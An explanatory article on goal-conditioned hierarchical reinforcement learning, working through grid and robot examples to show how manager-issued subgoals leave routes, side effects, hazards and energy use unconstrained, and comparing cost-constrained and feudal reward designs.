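# Subgoals that fix the end state but not the route: side effects and safety limits in goal-conditioned hierarchical reinforcement learning

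## Managers, workers, subgoals and costs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. Goal-conditioned hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the program into a manager, which picks a state for the system to reach, such as a position in a building, and a worker, which controls the motors and earns reward for reaching that state. The manager's command specifies only the destination, so a robot can knock over a shelf, cross a wet floor or drain its battery on the way and still earn full reward. Some designers accept this. Others restrict the route through the manager's command, the worker's training or a filter on the worker's actions, or add a general penalty for side effects, which are changes to the world that neither the task nor the command required.

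### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers often run tests on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. At each time step, the environment gives the agent a state, which consists of the torso's position, the joint angles, and the velocities of both. The agent responds with an action, here a set of torques on the joints. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which in a maze might be minus the ant's distance from the exit. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means adjusting it to increase the expected sum of rewards.

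Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A value function estimates the discounted sum of future rewards from a given state, and a Q-function does the same for a state and a first action. A network that learns either estimate is called a critic. The value of acting now should equal the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, and training reduces the difference between the two. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. If the reward leaves out an outcome, such as a broken vase, the critic's estimates leave it out too, and training does not teach the policy to avoid it.

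### One cycle of a two-level agent

Crossing a maze takes hundreds of torque decisions, and a single policy rarely finds the exit by chance. Hierarchy splits these decisions between a manager and a worker, which gives each a shorter problem. The idea of managers that set tasks for workers dates back to feudal reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, the version that much later work extends.

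A cycle of HIRO starts when the manager reads the state and issues a subgoal, in the form of a desired displacement from the present state. Suppose for simplicity that only the ant's horizontal position matters, that the ant stands at (0, 0), and that the manager issues the displacement (4, 3), a point five units away. The worker now acts for k steps. (Watanabe, Strong and Eldar (2022), in *SHIRO*, an extension of HIRO, set k to 10.) At each step the worker reads the state and the subgoal and outputs torques. Say the first step takes the ant to (0.8, 0.6). A fixed formula subtracts the movement from the displacement, which leaves (3.2, 2.4), so the destination itself stays where it was. The worker's intrinsic reward is minus the length of what remains:

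r = −‖s + g − s′‖

where s is the old state, g the displacement and s′ the new state. Here that gives −4. If the next step brings the ant to (1.6, 1.2), the reward is −3, and so on.

The environment also gives task reward during these steps, but the worker receives none of it. HIRO sums the task reward over the k steps and gives the total to the manager as its reward for choosing that subgoal. The manager then issues the next subgoal, whether or not the worker reached the last one. The manager therefore learns which subgoals tend to lead to task reward, while the worker learns only to reduce its distance to the subgoal.

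HIRO's manager learns partly from stored experience, but the worker keeps changing. A record that subgoal g once led from one state to another becomes outdated because the current worker would act differently given the same subgoal. HIRO corrects the record by replacing the subgoal, a step called "off-policy correction", which gives the method the last part of its name. It tries ten candidates and keeps the one under which the current worker would most probably have taken the stored actions.

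The scheme worked well for its time. Over ten training runs of ten million steps each, the best policies reached the end of a maze 99% of the time and crossed a chasm, which required the ant to push a block in first, 66% of the time. A single non-hierarchical policy made almost no progress on these tasks. HIRO is still a standard point of comparison. In *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) measured their method at 32.8% on the chasm task and their own implementation of HIRO at 9.6%, far below the original 66%. Nachum and colleagues reported the best policy found during training, which probably accounts for some of the gap, but results in this field vary a lot between implementations, and neither HIRO figure deserves much weight as an absolute measure.

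### The goal map

The example above kept only the ant's horizontal position. The goal map, φ, takes a full state and returns only the variables that a subgoal refers to. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Graph-Based Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, use a φ that returns the ant's x and y coordinates in their mazes, and one that returns the three coordinates of the hand for a robot arm. A subgoal that is a position, like the ant's, is called a waypoint.

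With a goal map φ, and with g now standing for the target itself, the intrinsic reward becomes −‖φ(s′) − g‖. (*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) has the same expression with the distance squared.) Under the x-and-y map, an ant earns the same reward whether it reaches the waypoint on its feet or on its back, and whether it walks in or arrives at full speed.

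How much φ keeps is a design choice. Nachum and colleagues kept every positional reading, including the joints, so their manager's subgoals are closer to poses than places, though they still omit velocities. They accepted that position alone would be the more natural subgoal for a walking robot, but keeping all the positional readings meant they did not have to decide which variables matter for each task. A narrower φ requires the designer to make that decision but gives the manager far fewer numbers to choose.

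### The sparse alternative

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) developed in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, appeared at about the same time as HIRO and rewards the worker differently. The worker receives −1 for every step that does not reach the subgoal and 0 for the step that does. Continuous variables require a tolerance, so Kim and colleagues, who use the same reward, count the goal as reached when φ(s′) lies within a preset distance δ of it. Without discounting, a six-step trip earns −5 and a nine-step trip −8, so the worker learns the quickest way. It gets a fixed number of attempts, generally 20 to 30 in the two-level agents that Levy and colleagues trained on simulated robots, and then the manager issues a new subgoal.

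The negative-distance reward gives the worker feedback at every step, but that feedback can be misleading. If a wall stands between the ant and the waypoint, the ant must first move away from the waypoint to get round it, which lowers its reward for a while. The sparse reward doesn't have this bias, but it gives an untrained worker almost nothing to learn from, because every step of every failed attempt earns the same −1. HAC addresses this with hindsight relabelling, which trains on a past attempt as if the state it reached had been the goal.

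HAC also differs in how it rewards the manager, and this difference matters more for safety than the first. Levy and colleagues wanted the manager to learn as though the worker were already perfect. So when the manager commands state A and the worker ends up in state B, HAC stores the episode as if the manager had commanded B. This substitution is sound only if the manager's reward depends only on where the worker ended up. Levy and colleagues therefore require the reward to be "independent of the path taken at lower levels", and they use −1 and 0 for the manager too. Liu and Jing illustrate the problem with rewards that depend on the path by describing two workers that reach the same spot, one having collected a task reward of 1 on the way and the other 10. One record cannot stand in for the other because the returns differ.

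A HIRO manager receives a total that reflects events along the route if those events affect the task reward, but a HAC manager receives no such total.

### Cost as a second number

In Ant Gather, one of HIRO's test tasks, the ant earns 1 for each apple it collects and −1 for each bomb it touches. An ant that collects three apples and touches two bombs scores 1, the same as one that collects one apple and touches no bombs. Including harm in the reward always sets how much gain offsets a given harm, and the designer has to guess that amount in advance. If the penalty is too small, the agent keeps causing harm, but if it is too large, standing still may become the best policy.

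The alternative is to track harm separately from reward. At each step, the environment returns a cost, which is zero or positive, alongside the reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses typical examples. In its navigation tasks, the cost of a step is the number of safety violations on that step, and in its running tasks, the cost is 1 whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit. Energy use could also be treated as a cost.

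A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with both accounts. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. Tetteh and Fleming set d to 25 over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so in the running tasks a policy may exceed the speed limit on 25 steps per episode, on average. The designer states how much harm is tolerable and never has to say how many apples a bomb is worth. Note that the definition has a single π in it. A two-level agent has two policies, and the CMDP by itself does not settle which of them should answer for the cost.

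### A price that rises while the limit is exceeded

The usual way to solve a CMDP brings the exchange rate back, but lets the training process find it. The method subtracts a charge from the objective:

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, call it "a learned penalty coefficient". The policy trains to maximise the whole expression at the current value of λ. Periodically, the algorithm measures the average cost and adds a small multiple of the violation to λ, never letting λ fall below zero.

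Suppose the cost limit d is 25, the Lagrange multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 0.01, and recent episodes cost 45 on average. The average is 20 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.7. This can change which route is better. If a shortcut brings 3 more units of reward and 5 more units of cost than the long route, its extra penalty under the old multiplier is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which makes it better by 0.5. The new multiplier raises that penalty to 3.5, which makes the shortcut worse by 0.5. If the average cost then drops to 20, the multiplier falls to 0.65.

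In practice the algorithm makes this comparison with two critics. One estimates future reward, the other estimates future cost, and the policy favours actions for which the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate is high. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) train their agents this way in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily costs are penalized, tends to lag because it accumulates past violations. Costs can climb well beyond the limit before the multiplier catches up, and it can stay high long after they have come down. Stooke and colleagues observed costs swinging above and below the limit throughout training. They damped the swings by making the multiplier also respond to the current size of the violation and its trend. Setting the multiplier directly to its best value does not solve the problem. Yu and colleagues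 point out that for a fixed policy this value is zero when the average cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed when it is above, with no gradual transition. Their method smooths that jump and can start penalizing costs before the average crosses the limit.

### What an expected-cost limit allows

The constraint applies to the average cost across episodes. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well below the limit of 25, even though one episode in ten reaches four times that limit.

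They also measured how far trained policies exceed the cost limit in their worst episodes. Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, the costliest tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of those policies also exceeded the limit in their mean cost, so the range overstates how much harm an average can hide. An algorithm called CPO (constrained policy optimization) is a clearer example. On one task its mean cost was 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned little reward, 2.9 against roughly 25 for the three best performers.

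When Tetteh and Fleming penalised cost more heavily in the navigation tasks, reward fell towards zero, but cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. In two of the running tasks, several methods brought that cost within the limit and kept the reward, apparently because episodes that were both safe and productive were already common there.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to meet the limit in every episode of learning, whereas many algorithms meet it only once training has converged. This matters when training on a real robot. But the limit still applies to an expectation over starting states and random disturbances, so any single run can exceed it.

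## What a subgoal leaves undecided

A subgoal specifies the values of a few variables at the moment the agent reaches it. It does not constrain the other variables at that moment or anything that happens earlier.

### The arrival gap and the route gap

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the paper that introduced hindsight relabelling, treat a goal as a yes-or-no test on states. With the goal map φ and the tolerance δ, the states that pass are

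G = { s : ‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ δ }

A route succeeds if it reaches any state in the subgoal's target set G before the subgoal expires, and all states in G count equally. In the robot-arm tasks in "Hindsight Experience Replay", the full state includes the angle and velocity of every joint and the position, rotation and velocity of every object. The goal specifies only the target position of a box or puck, as three numbers. Because the goal leaves out velocity, a puck sliding across the target at speed satisfies it just as a puck at rest there does.

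The test lets the variables that φ drops, such as velocity, posture, battery charge and the condition of everything else in the room, take any value when the worker arrives (the arrival gap). It also places no constraint on the states and actions before arrival (the route gap).

A designer can close the arrival gap by widening φ. Levy and colleagues do this in HAC, where subgoals are full states, including velocities. The route gap remains, because different routes can end in the same state. A wider φ also gives the manager more variables to set, and it may set them badly. If the state records whether a vase is whole, a full-state subgoal must specify either a whole vase or a broken one, and the rewards of −1 and 0 that HAC's manager receives don't favor the whole one.

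### Arriving at full speed

Leaving velocity out of the goal changes the fastest way for a worker to reach it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives the quickest trip for a robot with limited acceleration, which is to accelerate as hard as possible and then brake as hard as possible. A robot that can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² and has to stop at a target 4 metres away needs 2.8 seconds and peaks at 2.8 m/s halfway. If the goal specifies only position, braking wastes time, so the robot accelerates the whole way, reaches the target in 2.0 seconds and crosses it at 4 m/s.

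Simulated robots do much the same. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that lunges at its target and falls on arrival, and a robot arm that overshoots. Both policies were trained with a reward only for early arrival. The severity of the problem depends on the robot's body. An ant trained in the same way, with a deep enough network, learned to reach its goal in a maze and stay there. For the humanoid and the arm, the researchers had to count the goal as reached only after several consecutive steps inside the target region. This change addresses speed and balance on arrival but still doesn't constrain the route.

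A HIRO worker loses reward if it overshoots its subgoal, because its reward at each step is its negative distance from the subgoal until its k steps run out. A HAC worker's attempt ends when it reaches the subgoal, so it loses no reward by passing through. In both designs, the worker starts toward the next subgoal with whatever speed it has left from the last one.

### A grid with three hazard cells

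The route gap is easiest to see on a grid with no arrival gap. The worker moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. The state is just the worker's cell, and φ keeps all of it. The start S is (0,0) and the subgoal G is (4,0). The cells between them, (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), are hazards, and the row above is clear.

```
row 1   .  .  .  .  .
row 0   S  H  H  H  G
```

The straight route takes 4 steps and crosses all three hazards. The detour goes up, along the clear row and back down, and takes 6 steps. The table below compares the two routes under three common rewards for the worker, and its last column gives the penalty per hazard cell above which the detour is better.

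| Worker's reward | Straight route | Detour | Price needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −4 | −6 | 0.67 |
| 1 on arrival, discounted by 0.95 per step | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.03 |
| Minus the distance left after each step | −6 | −11.9 | 1.98 |

(HAC doesn't charge for the step that arrives. That adds 1 to both totals in the top row and changes nothing else.)

The straight route scores higher than the detour under all three rewards. The gap is largest under the distance reward, because the detour begins with a step away from the subgoal and runs beside the direct line for most of its length.

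For the per-step reward, a short formula shows why hazards make no difference. Suppose the attempt ends on arrival, and let T be the number of steps the worker takes before the one that arrives. As Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues show, the worker's value is then

Q = − Σ γᵗ Pr(T > t)

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each term is the discounted probability that the worker is still short of the goal. Without discounting, as *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) notes for the equivalent cost, the total is simply the expected arrival time. Nothing else about the route enters the formula. Two workers with the same distribution of arrival times have the same value, whatever they ran over.

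Some hazards affect arrival times. If the three cells were pits that ended the attempt, the straight route would never arrive, and the worker would learn the detour without a penalty. Mud that tripled the time per cell would have the same effect. The problem is hazards the worker gets through at full speed, such as a wet floor it happens not to slip on or a corridor with people in it.

Some training methods can give too little weight even to fatal hazards. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic to recognise the goals that tend to follow a given action. The critic's examples are states that the agent reached later in the same attempt. When an attempt ends in a crash, the method can use only the states before the crash, and it rescales their weights to sum to one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99,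 an attempt that crashes after 10 steps should carry a total weight of about 0.10, and one that lasts 200 steps about 0.87. After rescaling, both carry 1. An attempt that rushes to the goal and then crashes therefore counts as much as one that arrives and remains stable. The paper's examples include a simulated ant that reaches its goal too fast and overshoots into a wall, and a simpler robot that reaches its goal and then hits a moving obstacle. Restoring the missing weight improved survival across the 12 simulated tasks tested.

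### What a price on hazards does

The obvious fix is to subtract λ from the worker's reward for each hazard cell it enters. With a reward of −1 per step, the straight route has a return of −4 − 3λ and the detour still has a return of −6, so the detour is better when λ exceeds 2/3.

The right λ depends on the rest of the reward. A λ of 1 is enough under the per-step reward, far more than enough under the discounted arrival reward, and too low under the distance reward, which needs almost 2.

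The penalty per hazard cell, λ, needed to make the worker take a detour also depends on the layout. In this grid, a detour around a strip of hazards always adds two steps, however long the strip is, so the worker avoids a strip of n cells only if λ is above 2/n. With λ = 1, it goes around a strip of three but walks over a single hazard cell, since the penalty for crossing is 1 and the detour adds 2. Crossing is correct if one hazard cell really does as much harm as one extra step. But a designer who settled on λ = 1 because it produced the right behaviour on the long strip hasn't judged the two to be equally harmful, and the next subgoal may lead the worker across a single hazard cell that the designer wanted it to avoid.

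This is especially troublesome in a hierarchy, where the manager issues a new subgoal every few steps. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a cost function and its limit belong to one task, whereas each goal is in effect a separate task. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) likewise describes rewards that cover both reaching and avoiding as hard to construct in practice. The grid suggests a reason, since even with one kind of hazard and a fixed map, the threshold changes whenever the subgoal does.

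A time limit can prevent the worker from reaching the subgoal safely, however large the penalty λ. Suppose subgoals expire after 5 steps, the number of attempts that Levy and colleagues use in their worked example. A worker on the detour is at (4,1) when time runs out, one cell short, so the safe route can never succeed. If its total stops there, its return is −5, the same as for standing still at the start. If λ is above 1/3, both score better than crossing the hazards, so the worker learns behavior that never reaches the subgoal.

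HAC's manager may then learn the wrong thing. HAC occasionally tests a subgoal by having the worker attempt it without random exploration, and it penalises the manager if the worker misses. With a 5-step limit, the penalty is −5. The record of a failed test includes the state the worker reached, but the penalty does not depend on that state, and HAC sets the discount factor for these records to 0, which removes the state's value from the update. The manager therefore learns to stop choosing (4,0) from that starting point, whether the worker missed because it avoided the hazards or because it cannot walk at all.

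### A clear cell with a hazardous approach

The manager could pick a nearer subgoal that is itself well away from danger. The cell (2,1) is clear, and so are its neighbours to the left and right. From (0,0) it is three steps away by any of three routes:

- up, right, right, which crosses no hazards
- right, up, right, which crosses (1,0)
- right, right, up, which crosses (1,0) and (2,0)

At −1 per step, all three routes earn −3, so the reward favors none of them, and which one the worker learns may depend on the random seed. The distance reward favors the hazardous routes, which earn −2.41 each, while the safe route earns −3. The safe route goes up first, which leaves the worker 2 units from the subgoal, while the hazardous routes go right first, which leaves it only 1.41 away.

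The proportion of safe routes can shrink with distance. The cell (4,1), where the 5-step limit stranded the worker, is also clear. Five shortest routes lead to it from the start, one for each column in which the worker can step up. Only the route on which the worker steps up immediately avoids every hazard.

Hindsight relabelling turns bad routes into good training examples here. Suppose the manager sends the worker to (4,0), but the worker crosses the hazard cells (1,0) and (2,0) and ends up at (2,1). This failed attempt at (4,0) is relabelled as a correct example of how to reach (2,1) in three steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues compute the new reward from the state and the new goal alone, so it doesn't reflect the hazard cells the worker crossed. A separate record of cost could survive the relabelling, but only if someone adds one.

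A real robot can move dangerously on its way to a safe place without crossing any area marked unsafe. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot that accelerates too hard on its way to a safe subgoal. A map of safe positions would not detect this, because the violation is in the robot's velocity, and the robot passes through the same positions at a safe speed on other trips.

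### Harm that leaves nothing behind

The worker can do three kinds of harm on its way to a subgoal: the kind that hazard cells represent, side effects, and wasted resources. They differ in how much of the harm can still be observed once the worker arrives.

Passing through an unsafe state may leave no trace in the end state. A worker that crosses three hazards to reach (4,0) ends in the same cell as one that takes the detour. Widening φ to include more of the state doesn't help, because in this grid the cell is the entire state. Similarly, a robot can pass within a hand's breadth of a person without hitting anyone, and the danger is over before it reaches its subgoal.

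A designer can record such harm in the arrival state by adding a counter that goes up by one whenever the worker enters a hazard cell. The manager could then command "(4,0), with the counter at zero". This works only for hazards that the designer has listed and the sensors can detect.

### Changes that outlast the trip

If we replace the middle hazard with a vase and clear the other two cells, the straight route still takes 4 steps and the detour 6. But the harm from the straight route now persists after arrival, because the vase at (2,0) stays broken.

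A broken vase is a stock example of a side effect. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. They expect it to knock the vase over. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. On the grid, the advantage is two steps, or 0.08 of the discounted arrival reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) includes a similar example, a grid where the fastest path to the goal runs through a vase and the desired path goes round it.

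*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on a similar problem. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step and 50 for entering the goal cell, but a box stands in the way. The short path pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it, while a longer path pushes it sideways, so that the agent could still push it back. A second score, which the agent never receives, equals the reward minus 10 if the box ends up in a corner, or minus 5 if it ends up against a wall. After a million training steps each, both algorithms had learned to collect high reward but ignored whether the agent could move the box back.

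Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding side effects. The experiment is better evidence about the reward than about the algorithms. Each agent was a single policy with no manager, but its reward, a penalty for each step and a bonus for reaching the goal, was close to what a HAC-style worker receives. The result should therefore carry over to the worker.

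Unlike a crossed hazard, the broken vase and the cornered box can be recorded in the full arrival state, but φ discards this information when it reduces that state to a position. An inspector with access to the full state could find the damage by comparing it with the starting state, though formal measures of side effects use different comparisons. The inspector would also need to know which changes the task required. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contrasts breaking a vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is wrong, because the omelette task requires broken eggs.

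An agent can learn from the task reward to avoid some side effects. In Ant Push, another of HIRO's test tasks, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block until the block jams the way through. This lowers the task reward because the ant can no longer get close to the target. HIRO's manager is trained on that reward, and it learned to send the worker around the block and then have it push the block aside. Nachum and colleagues report success in 92% of trials for the best policies. A broken vase would not block the ant's way or change its later rewards, so neither the manager nor the worker would learn to avoid breaking it.

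### Energy and wear

Resource use can be a harm even on a route with no hazards and nothing to break. Suppose the start moves to (0,1) and the subgoal to (4,1), so the whole route is along the clear row. The worker can walk one cell per step, using 1 unit of energy, or run two cells per step, using 4 units. Walking takes 4 steps and 4 units in total, while running takes 2 steps and 8 units. With a reward of −1 per step, running earns −2 and walking −4, so the worker runs and uses twice the energy. Walking becomes the better choice only if the reward also subtracts more than 0.5 per unit of energy.

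Rewards that depend only on the state generally favor maximum effort. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) compares the optimal controls for a standard class of systems under different cost functions. When the cost function ignores effort, the optimal policy switches between the actuators' upper and lower limits. Adding a penalty proportional to effort introduces periods of coasting. Learned policies show a similar tendency. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard policy, trained without an energy term, as tending to use its thrusters aggressively and draw a lot of power.

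High-energy behaviour uses more electricity, and it can also wear out actuators and destabilise a robot's contact with the ground, according to *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025). Designers usually penalise joint torques or mechanical work. They also commonly penalise the size of the motor commands, but this is only a proxy for energy use. An underwater thruster's power draw varies nonlinearly with its thrust and depends on the direction, so two commands of equal size can use different amounts of energy.

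How much of this shows on arrival depends on what the state includes. A battery reading would show that 8 units had gone, and a goal map that kept the reading would let the manager command "(4,1), with at least 90 units left". But the total doesn't show how the worker used the energy. Two running steps drain the same 8 units as eight slow ones, but they load the motors at four times the normal rate. To enforce a limit on peak power, or on the heat and wear that come with it, the designer has to measure the worker's effort at each step.

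## The case for leaving the route to the worker

The first designers of manager–worker systems deliberately left the route to the worker. Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), modelled their system on a feudal estate, where each level sets tasks for the level below. Workers learn how to carry out commands, and managers learn which commands are worth giving. If the task reward penalizes damage, this division can also make a system safer, because the manager can learn to stop giving commands that lead to damage.

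### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under reward hiding, a worker receives reward for reaching its subgoal whether or not this helps with the task. If the manager sends an ant into a dead end, the worker receives full reward if the ant gets there and none if it happens upon the exit instead. This is useful early in training, when most subgoals are bad and the system may never have found the exit. A worker that received only task reward would have almost nothing to learn from. With reward hiding, it can become good at reaching places long before the manager learns which places matter.

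Information hiding limits what each level sees. The manager sees the state only as finely as its own commands divide it, and does not see which actions the worker chose. The worker sees its command but not the larger task. Dayan and Hinton made one exception that is important for safety. The manager also needs "some measure of the actual cost to the system" of carrying out each command. In their experiment this was the length of the path, but a designer could also include damage in the cost.

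Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a maze of 32 by 32 cells, which they split into quarters, then split each quarter again, and so on. A manager could command a move to the next region north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal inside the current region. The feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, which has no hierarchy, because many early moves carried out no command and so gave the higher levels nothing to learn from, but it later learned much faster. When the goal was moved, the system was slow to stop searching the old place, but it then explored efficiently because the lower levels had already learned to get around the maze. Dayan and Hinton had hardly tuned the learning settings, so the size of the feudal system's advantage is less reliable than the general pattern.

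### What the worker's freedom buys

A worker that can reach places can be reused for any task that consists of reaching places. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which keeps the feudal division of rewards, still lists reusable low-level behaviour among its benefits.

Managers can also be reusable, since they need no information about how the body moves. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Atari games. They first trained an agent that repeated each chosen action four times, then removed the repeats, so that the same movement took four times as many decisions. After they lengthened the manager's timescale to match and resumed training, the agent did better than agents that started from scratch. It benefited from its earlier training in every game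 they tried, whereas a non-hierarchical agent benefited only in Ms. Pacman. They suggest that a manager might also transfer between robots with different bodies, which is plausible but a much bigger change than the one they tested.

Rewarding the worker only for following commands also makes it predictable. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game in which one agent sees which of 12 landmarks is the target but cannot move, and the other can move but does not know the target. The feudal version makes the first agent the manager and rewards the second for approaching whichever landmark the manager names. It scored −7.8 per episode, where a score nearer zero means the mover stayed closer to the target. Two standard methods that gave both agents the task reward scored −16.0 and −19.3, and walking to the middle of the landmarks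 scored −19.6. With only three landmarks, the better of the standard methods did as well as the feudal one, so the feudal version seems to help when there are many possible commands to interpret.

Predictability matters for safety as well as speed. If a worker reliably takes the shortest route, a manager can steer it around a hazard by choosing subgoals whose shortest routes are safe.

### How the manager can correct a bad route

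Take the grid with three hazard cells between the start (0,0) and the goal (4,0), and suppose that the task reward is −1 per step and −10 per hazard cell. The worker still earns only −1 per step, so it ignores hazards and takes a shortest route to each subgoal. Each subgoal ends when the worker arrives. The manager receives the summed task reward, as in HIRO, and can compare sequences of commands:

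| Manager's commands | Steps | Hazard cells crossed | Manager's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 4 | 3 | −34 |
| (2,1), (4,1), (4,0) | 6 | 0, 1 or 2 | −6, −16 or −26 |
| (0,1), (4,1), (4,0) | 6 | 0 | −6 |

In the last row, each subgoal lies in a straight line from the one before, so there is only one shortest route to it, and that route is clear of hazards. The manager needs no information about where the hazards are or how the worker moves. It only has to learn that this sequence yields more reward. No one has to retrain the worker or set a separate penalty for each subgoal. The manager that Nachum and colleagues trained learned something similar in Ant Push. Pushing the block straight ahead brings the ant closer to the target at first but then obstructs the path, so the manager learned to send the ant around the block to push it aside.

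This is a good argument, and it may be all a designer needs in a simulator with a complete task reward. But on the grid, the manager needs three commands instead of one to keep the worker safe, and two of them move the worker by a single cell. The more scattered the hazards are, the closer together the subgoals have to be. If the manager has to choose every cell, it is making the worker's decisions, and the hierarchy no longer shortens the manager's problem.

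### Where the correction fails

The manager can only correct for harm that lowers the task reward, and the task reward often leaves harm out. *S3* (2026), which presents a method for choosing subgoals, describes the environment's reward as typically sparse, with a positive signal only when the agent reaches the goal. With a reward of 1 on arrival and any discounting, the manager on the grid prefers the single command (4,0) because the agent then arrives two steps sooner, so both levels favour the hazardous route.

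Sometimes no available command has a safe shortest route. Suppose the manager commands blocks of cells instead of single cells, as Dayan and Hinton's managers do, and each block is two cells wide and two high. The hazardous row and the clear row above it fall in the same blocks. From (0,0), the quickest way into the next block is two steps right, over two hazards, and no command distinguishes this route from the one along the clear row. The manager can learn that going east incurs penalties but not how to reduce them. Dayan and Hinton warned that the manager's coarse view could make a problem insoluble, because what happens next depends on details that the manager doesn't see. Similarly, a manager whose subgoals are only positions has no direct way to command a slow approach.

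Even when the manager finds a command that avoids the harm, it may give up a useful destination. A worker that reaches (2,1) through two hazards could take an equally short route without any. The manager can't specify that route, so it learns to avoid (2,1), although the destination was fine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a manager may learn "strange compensating behavior" when a worker can't carry out its subgoals reliably, and advises designers to test the worker separately before blaming the manager. The same advice seems sensible when a worker carries out its subgoals reliably but dangerously.

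The manager also learns only after damage has happened. On the grid, it must send the worker across some hazards before it can learn that the command is bad, and rare harms take much longer to show up. If a wet floor makes a robot fall once in 100 crossings, the first fall comes after about 100 crossings on average, and until then the short route looks better. This hardly matters in simulation, but a real robot has to fall before the manager can learn to avoid the route.

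What the manager has learned can also go out of date as the worker continues to train. Suppose the worker switches from the clear route to (2,1) to the one that crosses two hazards. Its own reward stays the same, so nothing in its training opposes the switch, but the manager's total falls from −6 to −26. The manager receives no sign of the switch until the damage occurs. Ahilan and Dayan made their workers more stable by training them for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn. This would help the manager here too, but the worker will still learn routes without regard to damage unless its reward includes damage.

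### Adding task reward to the worker's reward

Dayan's own later work relaxed reward hiding. In a second game, Ahilan and Dayan had three workers cover three targets among six landmarks. They penalized the workers, whose movements cause the collisions, for bumping into each other, and left the manager to concentrate on the targets. The workers rarely collided, while agents trained with the two standard methods collided more than four times as often. Those methods also had no hierarchy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from penalizing the workers instead of the manager.

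FeUdal Networks go further and give the worker all of the task reward. The worker maximises

R + αRᴵ

where R is the task return, Rᴵ is the intrinsic return for following the manager's goals, and α sets how much following them counts. The goals are directions in a state space that the network learns for itself, and the intrinsic reward measures how well the worker's recent movement lines up with them. Vezhnevets and colleagues also tried a purely feudal version, whose worker received only the intrinsic reward, and it performed worse than the full system. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that giving the worker a weighted share of the task reward made learning converge faster. Neither result is about safety, but they do suggest that strict reward hiding costs some performance.

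With the mixed reward, a worker loses reward as soon as it does damage, if the task reward penalizes that damage. On the grid, suppose the task reward subtracts p for each hazard cell and nothing for each step, while the intrinsic reward is −1 per step. The worker given the single command (4,0) now takes the detour whenever p is above 2α/3. The designer therefore still has to set the penalty correctly, and the right size depends on α, which sets how strongly the worker is supposed to follow commands. Details of training can also distort the penalty. In the Atari experiments, Vezhnevets and colleagues clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so a loss of 100 counted the same as a loss of 1. They also set the worker's discount factor to 0.95, so a penalty that arrives 50 steps after its cause counts for about 8% of its value.

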